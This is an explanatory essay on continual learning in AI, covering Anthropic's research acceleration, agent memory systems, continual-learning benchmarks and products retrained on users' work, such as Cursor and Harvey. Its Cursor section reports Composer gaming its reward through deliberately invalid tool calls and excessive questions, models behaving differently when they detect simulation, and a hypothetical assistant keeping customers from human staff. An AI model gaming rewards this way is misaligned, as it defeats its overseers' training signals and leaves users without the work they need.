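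Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that point. That conclusion has since come into question. After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees, METR estimated in its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

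The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models.

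METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

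In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Even if METR's estimate is right, the company as a whole is only about twice as fast. The difference may come from inflated self-reports, as in the 2025 trial, or from bottlenecks such as computing power for experiments.

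Five days after METR's report, Anthropic changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended filing for the company's stock-market listing, in which Anthropic states that it has met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the document accompanying its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The August finding is therefore out of date for the company, though it may still hold for each model Anthropic has released.

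### What this means for automating research first

Models that learn poorly on the job already seem to have made AI research considerably faster, so that weakness has not blocked the early stages of the plan Patel doubted. Under that plan, labs would automate AI research first and leave the automated researchers to discover how models can learn at work.

The later stages are less certain. METR found that the gain so far comes mainly from AI helping people, not from fully autonomous work, although there are signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. In McCandlish's summary of the report, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The measured progress is also on tasks with clear answers. Testing a method that lets a model learn from a year of closing one company's books could take a year, and faster coding would not shorten that.

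If research on learning on the job went twice as fast throughout, Patel's five to ten years for reaching human level would become two and a half to five. Bottlenecks would lengthen this, and further acceleration would shorten it. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but changed its mind about them several times as it received more data. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that matters most for this question.

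### Revenue against wages

The gap of four orders of magnitude that Patel saw in December 2025 between the laboratories' revenue and knowledge workers' wages has narrowed quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown several times over since the start of 2026, when it was about $10 billion. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), reported the figure for the end of July on the word of one source. Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), also relied on unnamed sources. Both figures are unaudited, and both project a short period over a whole year. Taking Patel's $50 trillion for the world's wages:

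$50 trillion / ($65 billion + $70 billion) ≈ 370

That figure covers all wages. Patel puts the pay of knowledge workers alone in the tens of trillions. If it were $20 trillion, it would be about 150 times the two laboratories' revenue, a gap of a little over two orders of magnitude, not four. Patel had forecast that models would start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, once laboratories had made significant progress on continual learning. The two companies may already be more than halfway to $200 billion a year. This supports Amodei's claim that models can earn a great deal before anyone solves learning on the job.

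But revenue is a rough measure of usefulness. It can understate how useful a tool is, because customers buy one only if they expect it to be worth more than its price. It can also rise much faster than the amount of work done with the tool. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer who opened pull requests grew from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer grew to about 1.7 times their earlier level over the same period, so the company was paying more than ten times as much in AI fees per pull request.

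## Agents that learn from their own notes

In jobs that lack a written record like a codebase, an agent would have to write its own. *CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an agent that improved at tasks in a simulated science laboratory by repeating them and updating a memory, while its weights stayed fixed. The memory also raised its first-attempt score on new tasks by 13 points. How much of a job an agent can learn this way is still an open question.

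### From a correction to a rule

To benefit from a lesson a month later, an agent has to record it, store it, find it again and apply it. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe how a memory system called Spark handles these steps. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark.

When a task ends, the harness has the agent review the session and any feedback, then write one rule in the form "when X, then Y". The agent adds a question that a later agent might ask during a task. After the March close, the rule might be "when the haulier has not billed by month end, estimate freight from the delivery notes", and the question might be "What do I do about a missing freight bill?" Spark discards low-value rules and merges duplicates. In April, the agent searches with a description of its problem. Spark returns the rules that match best, favouring those that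 earlier agents rated as useful, and the agent decides whether any fits.

Learning from notes can fail at the first step, when the agent writes the note. If a financial controller says only that the March profit was wrong, the agent may not know which entry caused the error. So when an agent knows that it failed but not why, Tablan and colleagues let it record only what to avoid. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) compares four ways of having agents write reusable instructions from experience. Repeated revision helped mainly when the feedback came from outside, and agents that relied on their own feedback did not improve with more rounds. A good note also leaves out what the model will already know in its next session. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that models write poor notes partly because they can't easily tell whether they know something from their weights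 or from the current session.

When an agent keeps lessons from different kinds of work in one memory, a lesson that helps with one kind can harm another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that learns a rule for fixing errors at the boundaries of a range. If the rule goes into a shared memory, it may later appear in the prompt for a sorting problem and lower the agent's score on that problem. Condensing old notes to save space also loses information. Tablan and colleagues cite research by Zahn and Chana in which condensing destroyed 60% of the facts.

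The agent may also never look up a good rule in its notes. For example, it won't search for advice about a missing freight bill if it doesn't notice that the bill is missing. *SkillLearnBench* attributes most of the shortfall in current methods to skills that agents didn't use or that failed to guide them correctly. By contrast, according to the LessWrong essay, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, keeps mentioning stored notes that are irrelevant to the conversation.

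An agent can apply a sound lesson too strictly. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 had to build a predictive model under a time limit. It began with a long test of five models and reached the deadline with nothing to submit, so it wrote itself a rule to produce a valid answer within about three minutes. On a later task it followed the rule, trained a modest model on part of the data and made only two valid submissions, scoring 0.978 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A copy with no memory of the earlier failure made eight and scored 0.998. Other jobs were slowing the computer during these runs, so the rule may not account for the whole gap.

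### When the same case comes back

Notes should help most when the same situation recurs, as the late freight bill does every month. Tablan and colleagues tested this on the banking part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which another language model plays the customer. The agent has to find the rules it needs among about 700 policy documents and passes if the bank's records end up correct.

Every agent tried each of the 97 tasks four times, attempting all of them once before repeating any. An agent without memory could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. An agent with Spark started with an empty store. After each attempt, it learned whether it had passed. In some runs, it also learned the correct sequence of actions if it had failed. The researchers then froze the notes that each model had built from corrections and gave them to the other model. The table shows the share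 of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | No memory | Told pass or fail | Given corrections | Reading the other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not run | 39.7% | 31.4% |

With corrections, Mistral Large, an open model, solved 9 tasks on its first attempts and 23 on its fourth. Without memory, its results stayed about the same.

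On τ-bench's strictest score, however, memory made no difference to Mistral Large, which got 3.1% in all three of its own conditions. If an agent passes c of its four attempts at a task, the benchmark's score for k attempts is the chance that k of them, picked at random, all passed:

C(c, k) / C(4, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An agent that fails once, learns, and then passes three times scores 3/4 for k = 1, 1/2 for k = 2, 1/4 for k = 3 and 0 for k = 4. A finance director would much prefer this agent to one that got all four months wrong, but both score 0 on the strictest measure, k = 4.

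Tablan and colleagues argue that the agent did more than store answers, because the simulated customer phrases things differently each time and a rule has to be fairly general if another model can use it. But their results show little sign that lessons carried over between tasks. When an agent first tried the last tasks, its store already held lessons from nearly all the others, yet first attempts went no better than without memory. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark, where each task tends to depend on its own rule. An accounts agent with the same ability would handle the haulier correctly in April but might gain nothing when the company changed its insurer.

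The notes carried over between models. Mistral Large did better with Claude Sonnet 5's notes than with its own, and Sonnet, the stronger model, also gained from Mistral Large's notes. The gains were unequal mainly because Sonnet had solved 49 tasks that Mistral Large never solved alone, while Mistral Large had solved only 7 that Sonnet never solved alone. On both sets of tasks, the model using the other's notes succeeded in about 31% of attempts, though 7 tasks are too few for a firm figure. If this holds elsewhere, a company could change its AI supplier and keep much of what its old agent had learned.

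The setup was favourable because the feedback was always prompt and correct, which a controller's would not always be. The correct sequence of actions is also close to an answer key. The team ran each condition once, and the company has a stake in the result, although it has released the data and software for others to check.

### When the next task is only similar

In most jobs, new work resembles earlier work without repeating it. To measure how well AI models learn on such work, Qin and colleagues gave five models nine groups of three to five related machine learning problems. One group, for example, covered several forecasts of electricity demand and solar power. Each model worked through the problems both as a persistent agent, which kept its session and files from one problem to the next, and as a reset agent, which began each problem with a new session and an empty folder. Both agents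 had 30 minutes per problem.

The main measure rewards an agent for finding good solutions early. If solution j finishes at time tⱼ and scores rⱼ on a hidden test, and B is the time limit, then

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ max{ rⱼ : tⱼ ≤ t } dt

This is the score of the best solution so far, averaged over the whole period, with the score counted as zero until the agent has a valid solution. The table shows the persistent agents' lead over the reset ones, in points on a 100-point scale.

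| Model | Average over the time limit | First solution | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.0 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Persistence helped every model do well sooner, but hardly any had a better final result because of it. Judged by the best solution found up to each point, the persistent agents led by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through, 15.7 at halfway, 6.5 at three quarters and 1.2 at the deadline.

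For Kimi K3, nearly all of the gain was a faster start. Its persistent copy had a valid solution after 9.5 minutes on average, and its reset copy after 18.7. The reset copy's final solutions scored about 73, and having a solution of that quality 9.2 minutes earlier would add

73 × 9.2 / 30 ≈ 22 points

which is close to the 21.3 that the researchers measured. When they started each agent's clock at its first valid solution, Kimi's advantage shrank to 1.5 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 kept a large one, of 6.6 points.

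Sonnet 4.6 was also the only model whose final solutions improved much, and about 6.6 points of its 7.6-point gain came from two of the nine groups. The strongest models had the least to gain, perhaps because they already did well starting with an empty folder. In the artificial groups, where all the tasks drew on the same underlying data, most models' lead was larger on later tasks than on the first, which suggests some learning. A long history may also hurt performance. After six earlier problems, GPT-5.4 scored 31 points lower than a fresh copy on the time-averaged measure, though this was a single trial.

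A persistent agent keeps its code and its entire conversation as well as its conclusions, so these results don't show what notes alone can do. Qin and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment on the energy forecasts. Every problem began in a new session, and the agent could carry over only written cards. Each card recorded a claim, the evidence for it, when it applied and when it would fail. Some agents received cards from earlier problems in the same group, some received cards from an unrelated group, and some got none.

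Relevant cards raised Sonnet 4.6's final score by 14.7 points over having no cards, but irrelevant cards raised it by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the gains were 5.0 and 4.8. For Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant cards made almost no difference. The cards may have helped by giving general advice that would apply to any forecast, or the gains may be due to chance, since the experiment covered only four scored problems. Either way, the experiment gives no evidence that knowing about the particular group of problems improved the final result.

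Relevant cards did change how the agents began. An OpenAI agent forecasting solar power read in its cards that such data tend to follow a daily cycle. It checked the cycle's length in the new data, found it was about 288 measurements rather than the 96 it had expected, and corrected the model. Its first solution had an error of 0.54 and its final one 0.41, compared with 1.41 and 0.48 for a copy with irrelevant cards. On another forecast, Sonnet 4.6 read 21 cards that closely matched its data, used the method they recommended and had a valid solution in 9.2 minutes. A copy with irrelevant cards took 21.4 minutes but explored more widely and ended with a smaller error, 0.543 against 0.588. The agent with no cards did slightly better, at 0.538.

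Reused programs may explain more of the persistent agents' speed. In one group, Sonnet 4.6 recognised that a new forecast had the same structure as the last, ran its old code with refitted settings and dropped a component that no longer helped. Its first solution beat the reset copy's final one. The researchers did not test code, conversation history and conclusions separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

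*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) also measured how much models gain from experience, separately from their initial ability, in fields from database queries to epidemic forecasts. Keeping earlier work in the context window beat the dedicated memory systems it tested. Agents often read too much into what they had just seen, or failed to reuse what they knew. A summary can lose details that the next task needs, which may also be why models did better at the ARC-AGI-3 games when the harness kept their reasoning.

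Memory systems are still better than nothing when the answer lies in an earlier session. *SCLATE* (2026) reports a test of 346 rounds with ten models, and every kind of memory beat having none. But an added memory system did worse than the harness's own notes in 11 of 50 comparisons, so buying extra memory software may make a company's agents worse.

### Five assignments in one job

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 sequences of assignments, called ladders, covering 89 roles from accountancy to law. Each ladder has five levels, and an agent has to pass each level to reach the next.

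In one ladder, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor design. At the first level, it compares the old version with the latest one and works out which bug fixes affect the team's chip. At the second level, a colleague asks on Slack whether the chip's count of completed instructions can be trusted. The agent has to measure the errors in a simulation and use its earlier list of fixes to explain them. At the third level, the team decides to keep the old design and patch it. The agent should remember from the first level that one of the fixes needs a signal the old design lacks. It also has to rerun all its earlier tests before and after patching.

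At the fourth level, a security architect must approve the patched design, so the agent has to demonstrate on the team's own version which security fixes matter, without breaking the patches. At the fifth, it writes a notice of known faults for two chips already on sale. One of them uses an even older design, so the agent repeats its tests on that design and corrects an existing draft wherever the measurements disagree with it. The grader's checklist grows from 25 items at the first level to 36 at the last.

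Much of what the agent needs to carry forward is explicit, such as a list of fixes, a set of tests or a missing signal. It could keep these in notes or reopen the workbook it made at the first level, since files and application records last for the whole ladder. A good score may therefore reflect careful record-keeping.

The team ran 17 combinations of model and harness through all the ladders in one fixed order, with the weights frozen and the notes kept throughout. Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness did best, passing 42.17% of the levels with one submission per level. When it could try once more after a hint about which part of its failed submission was wrong, it passed 47.67% and finished 28 of the 120 ladders.

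These percentages look worse than the agent's work, because the benchmark counts every level that an agent never reached as a failure. The pass rates for the five levels imply that Opus 5 passed 286 of the 600 levels in the run with hints. Each of the 92 ladders that it didn't finish ended at one failed level, so it never saw the remaining 222. Its success rate on the levels it attempted was

286 / (286 + 92) ≈ 76%

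That figure is biased upward because an agent stays longer in the ladders that suit it. A submission has to satisfy every item on a checklist, 27 on average, and the AI grader disagreed with people on about 3% of items, so a single grading error could end a ladder.

None of these numbers measures learning. The team acknowledges that isolating learning would take a matched run with the harness reset to its initial state before each ladder, and it did not do one. The 5.5-point gain between Opus 5's two runs measures the value of a hint and a second chance, which would help even an agent with no memory.

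The software around a model, called a harness, matters a great deal. In the run with hints, the same six models passed an average of 28.17% of levels with the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.75% with OpenClaw. Differences in how the two harnesses keep notes may be part of the reason. But a harness also controls how the agent uses its tools and how long it keeps working, and Hermes-Agent used almost twice as many tokens.

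### Whether notes can carry a skill

The most optimistic view is that these are teething troubles. *When Memories Get Good* argues that long contexts and better notes can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. At the end of each task, the model writes a few short memories, which stay in its context permanently, and longer documentation, which it opens when needed. If the context window holds a million tokens, a task needs 500,000 of them, and the model adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each of ten tasks a day, the space lasts

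(1,000,000 − 500,000) / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

By then the vendor may have released a better model, which inherits the notes and condenses them. The author says the figures are invented to show how much room there is, and thinks most agents would need far less. The calculation leaves out the cost of holding so much context in memory, which Patel considers prohibitive.

The author also proposes training models to take notes. After a task, the model would write notes, and fresh copies with access to them would then attempt the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The model's reward would be the copies' combined results, minus a penalty for the length of the notes. Including unrelated tasks should teach the model when to ignore its notes, which Kimi K2.5 got wrong. The author has not tried the method, but it requires no new kind of training.

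On this view, an agent keeps facts about a particular company in its notes, but general skills such as using Excel come with the next model, so laboratories would still have to train those skills in.

The author expects newer models to take better notes, but the evidence is mixed. In the study by Qin and colleagues, persistence improved final results least for the two strongest models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the *Continual Learning Exam*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 30.67% of levels with hints, while its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, passed 33.67% in the same harness. Neither result directly measures the quality of notes.

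Patel thinks better notes would not be enough. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) compares learning a job to learning the saxophone, which a child does by blowing into the instrument, listening to the sound and adjusting. His later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast describes a different method, in which each student tries the saxophone once, writes down what went wrong and hands the instrument to another beginner. Every student would still be playing for the first time, however good the notes became.

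Patel's saxophone comparison is right about skills that people can't put into words, but it fits models poorly in other ways. A model that reads notes about a company's accounts has already practised accounting in training, so the notes only need to supply what is specific to that company. Notes can also contain working programs. Sonnet 4.6 saved forecasting code in its notes that ran immediately on the next problem, while a saxophonist can't write down her finger movements in a form that another player's hands can execute. The students in Patel's story are also equally inexperienced, whereas Mistral Large improved by reading the notes of a much better model.

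How widely Patel's objection applies depends on how much of a job resembles playing an instrument. The benchmarks can't settle that, because they all score the work against a hidden test, a correct final record or a written checklist. When experts can describe good work in that much detail, an agent can probably write down much of what it learns about doing it. Patel and his video editor probably could not write such a checklist for their work.

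## Cursor and other products retrained on their users' work

Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, collects programmers' reactions to its suggestions and uses them to change its models' weights, sometimes several times a day. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had bought the company, and according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), the product became Grok Build on 30 November. The accounts of its retraining predate the sale.

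### Learning when to show a suggestion

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. Each time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model can display a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the next edit can't be predicted from the code, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

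A separate filter can decide which suggestions to show. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, had one. It scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor's engineers preferred to train the Tab model itself, since it already represents the code in much more detail than those 11 features do.

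They needed a reward that favours showing a suggestion only when the user is likely enough to want it. Suppose the threshold is a 25% chance of acceptance. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If the user has a 40% chance of accepting a suggestion, the model gains 0.15 on average by showing it. At 10% it loses 0.15 on average, so it does better to show nothing. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it leads to further edits elsewhere in the code.

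Training then follows the policy gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the average reward fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model showed, π is the probability of showing it under the weights θ, and R is the reward. The average E must be taken over suggestions made with the current weights. After an update, the existing data come from the old weights, so Cursor releases the updated model, collects reactions to its suggestions and trains again. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Cursor receives 25 to 33 million requests, many of which lead to no suggestion.

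The model that came out of this made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying the two gives

0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, the number of rejected suggestions fell by about 30%. Acceptance is also close to what the reward measures, so the result shows that the training did what Cursor intended. It is weaker evidence that anyone finished their work sooner.

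GitHub has also used developers' feedback to improve Copilot's completions. *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more characters that users accepted and then kept. The second measure is stricter, because a programmer may accept a completion and delete it a minute later. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) calls Cursor's Tab the first successful use of online RL to improve a live service. Lyft had already improved its matching of drivers to riders this way in 2021, so the claim could be true only of language models.

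### Retraining a coding agent

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor had begun to retrain it on live use. Cursor's main reason was that a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer much more faithfully than the programmer, who gives the instructions and judges the results. Federico Cassano of Cursor gave another reason in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He said a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulation, and it then tries tricks it doesn't use with real customers.

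Each round of retraining starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, uses them to update all the weights, and runs tests to check that the new version hasn't become worse at anything important. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it. A round takes about five hours.

Cursor tested the results by giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5. Retraining made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase, cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and reduced waiting time by 10.3%. These are small gains, and it takes a lot of data to see them at all. A common rule of thumb for the number of cases needed per version is

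n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the starting rate and d is the change. Cursor published only the changes, but suppose that users had been keeping 80% of edits. A gain of 2.28% is then about 1.8 percentage points, and n is 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.018², or about 7,900 edits. A programmer who receives 20 edits a day would have to work with each version for more than a year and a half to notice the difference. Jackson and colleagues say that the training signal itself is noisy and needs large batches before it yields any progress.

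Live training also gave Composer new ways to score well without doing the work. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward. Training makes low-scoring attempts less likely, and since the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1, unscored attempts become more likely. To fix this, Cursor began counting invalid calls as failures.

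The other exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking the user a question instead of attempting a difficult change. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward kept Composer from asking more and more of them, and its rate of edits would have dropped sharply. Engineers noticed the trend while monitoring the agent and changed the reward.

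Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder for a model to get away with in live use, because real users complain, whereas in a simulator a cheat raises the score. This holds if the reward captures what users want, which it did not in either of these cases. Whether an edit survives is also an imperfect measure, because a faulty edit will survive if nobody reads it, and He and colleagues found that programmers now review less of the code that agents write.

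Cursor still trains its models on practice tasks before releasing them. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training, further pre-training and then large-scale reinforcement learning. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor warned, however, that training on such tasks had made the model more prone to reward hacking.

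Patel claimed in December 2025 that practice would be pointless once models could learn on the job. Cursor's case is limited evidence against this, because it already had a way to learn from work and still multiplied the amount of practice it gave its models. But its method adjusts a model to its users' average reactions, which is not the self-directed learning Patel meant. Cursor's decision does fit his later view of what practice is for.

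### How much data it takes

Conditions for retraining Tab on its users' work are unusually good. Every user supplies evidence on the same question, which is whether a programmer wants this suggestion now. The answer comes within seconds and concerns one small action, so nobody has to work out which of many steps caused the result. A mistake distracts the user only briefly, so Cursor can try out new versions on paying customers. Accidents, such as a programmer rejecting a good suggestion because the phone rang, average out over so many users, as they do for Lyft.

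In the later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that models learn very little from each example when their weights are updated. As a result, he says, every online-learning product so far has had to learn the same thing from millions of users, rather than different things for different people.

A programmer who triggered 1,000 Tab requests a day would need 25,000 working days, or about a century, to produce the 25 million that Cursor receives in one of its shorter rounds. A company with 800 such programmers would need about six weeks, so a large software firm might be able to adapt an autocomplete model to its own habits, though slowly. An accounts department, which closes its books twelve times a year, would produce much less data.

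Saving a lesson as a written note takes far less user feedback than retraining a model. Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* gives an example in which an agent answers questions about invented sales data. The agent reported 11,450 orders for 2025, and a user complained that the number looked too high. The agent had included test orders, and the correct figure was 10,891. A language model drafted a diagnosis, someone responsible for the data confirmed that test orders should be left out, and the system stored the rule. When a different user asked about the first half of 2026, the agent gave the correct count of 5,451 instead of 5,734. This is a vendor's demonstration, but it shows that one complaint can be enough when someone can put the lesson into words.

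Longer tasks will make feedback scarcer for Cursor as well. Users now usually respond within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for several hours between user responses, and hope that clearer feedback on finished work will make up for getting less of it. They are also exploring versions of Composer for single organisations whose code follows unusual patterns, but have not said how much data each would have to supply.

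### Models for one company or profession

Trajectory, a start-up founded by former researchers from Apple and Google DeepMind, sells this kind of retraining to other companies. According to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, which summarises a TechCrunch report from November 2026, a customer chooses an open model, connects it to its own applications and collects judgments of the model's work, and Trajectory retrains the model on those judgments. One customer is Decagon, which makes customer-service assistants. When Decagon's assistant cannot resolve a query, it passes the conversation to a person, and according to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026), Trajectory uses those conversations to prevent similar failures.

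Handovers to human staff are a convenient signal in customer service, where success is harder to measure than in programming, but the signal is easy to exploit. If the reward only penalised handovers, the assistant could raise its score by keeping dissatisfied customers from reaching a person, much as Composer avoided penalties by asking questions.

Trajectory retrains its models weekly and aims to do so hourly or after every interaction, according to MediaPost. With faster updates, a customer with modest traffic may not collect enough feedback on a model before a newer one replaces it, a problem Cursor avoids with its two-hour rounds. AI Engineer, the website of a series of industry conferences, describes Trajectory's research on using a form of distillation to learn from sessions with models that have since been replaced.

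Inc. Russia reports that Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, uses Trajectory for contract analysis, and that Rogo uses it for valuing companies. Trajectory says its service brings their systems closer to the level of experienced professionals, but the numerical result it offers comes from a benchmark, not customers' work. According to ZenML's summary, *Rapid Post-Training of Open-Weight Models for Legal AI Applications* (2026), Trajectory trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark in less than 24 hours, raising the share of held-out tasks the model completed from 0% to 5.8%.

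Harvey has published more detail about similar work with other suppliers. Each task in its benchmark gives the agent a short request from a law-firm partner and a folder of documents, and another language model grades the result against a checklist. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* describes RL on an open model, GLM-5.1. After training, the model satisfied 91.3% of checklist items, up from 85.3%, and got every item right in 12.6% of tasks, up from 5.9%. The 180 test tasks had roughly 55 items each, so even the trained model missed about five items per task on average.

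The model mostly learned general habits that a lawyer at any firm would want. It began producing a document every time, which corrected 185 items. It stopped rounding figures carelessly, for example from 1.9 to 2, which corrected 243, and it invented fewer facts about the source documents, which corrected 70. But it got slightly worse in some areas of law that the training tasks seldom covered.

Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* reports a larger effort, which started from the open model Kimi K3. Harvey trained a small additional set of weights on about 1,750 legal exercises, with more than 10,000 attempts in each pass through them. One attempt could take over 1,000 turns, and the training used about 150 graphics processors for two months. The model completed almost twice as many held-out tasks as before, a gain of 9 percentage points. On a separate set of 50 contract tasks, the gain was 2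 points, equal to one task.

Harvey also found gains on other organisations' legal tests that the model had not seen in training, which suggests that the skill carried over. But some of the model's lead over other models comes from Harvey's harness. On one of those tests, APEX Agents, Kimi K3 without Harvey's training scored 58.8% in the published results and 67.5% in Harvey's harness.

Harvey used no customer data in any of this training. The exercises came from synthetic material, public legal documents and hired experts, so Tenet acquired its skills the same way the laboratories' models do, but for only one profession. Confidentiality is probably a large part of why Harvey avoided customer data, since the files most useful for teaching a model about a law firm belong to the firm's clients. In *Continual Learning*, a talk hosted by Sequoia Capital, an investor in Trajectory, Trajectory's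 founders discuss how to learn from interactions without training on customer data at all.

Harvey and another start-up, Engram, have come closest to teaching a model about a single firm. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights about 100 million tokens of invented client files. The model explored the files, condensed them into a million tokens of notes and then trained on exercises it had generated, which put some of the knowledge into its weights. Harvey reports that the model satisfied over 15% more checklist items when searching for relevant past cases and used 58% fewer tokens on the tasks it completed. The method doesn't depend on millions of users because the model generates its own exercises from the documents. But the firm is fictional, and the model learned from existing files, not from the results of its own work.

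The amount of material differs enormously between these methods.

| System | What it learns from | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | users accepting or rejecting suggestions | 25–33 million requests arriving per update |
| Cursor Composer | users' responses to an agent's work | billions of tokens per update |
| Harvey Tenet | legal exercises with checklists | about 1,750 exercises, over 10,000 attempts per pass |
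| Harvey and Engram's firm model | one invented firm's files | about 100 million tokens, plus self-made exercises |
| Snowflake's agent | a user's complaint | one approved rule, with no change to the weights |

### Whether this is learning on the job

Tab learns on the job in a narrow sense, because it gets better at predicting edits from users' responses to its predictions. Millions of people share the same model, so a programmer who rejects a suggestion helps make it slightly better for everyone. But its suggestions won't reflect a decision her team made that day unless the decision appears in the code it is given.

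nathom, in *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, makes this distinction in general terms. Retraining a model every month on successful sessions would improve its general understanding of the world, but its knowledge of the present situation would still exist only in its context window. nathom concludes that such retraining could produce very strong coding agents without letting them take over whole jobs. Askhoma's *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup*, a copy of a WIRED article, likewise allows that critics could deny that Trajectory has built true continual learning.

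Frequent retraining on shared tasks is therefore the better description of Cursor's products, and of what Harvey has published so far, except that Harvey trained on exercises. The objection is weaker when a company retrains a private copy on its own work, because that copy could learn the company's habits if the same situations come up often enough. The accounts model might learn how the controller likes journal entries worded, which comes up hundreds of times a month. The haulier's late bill comes up too rarely, so that lesson would still have to go in the notes.

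## Moving the lessons of a session into the model's weights

One sentence in its context can teach an accounts model that the haulier bills late, but Cursor's kind of retraining needs far more examples than one company produces. Several research groups are trying to build models that learn as quickly as they do in a session and then keep the lesson in their weights. Patel argues in his later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that models can't master whole jobs without this, because a context that grows with every lesson eventually takes up too much memory.

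### What context costs in memory

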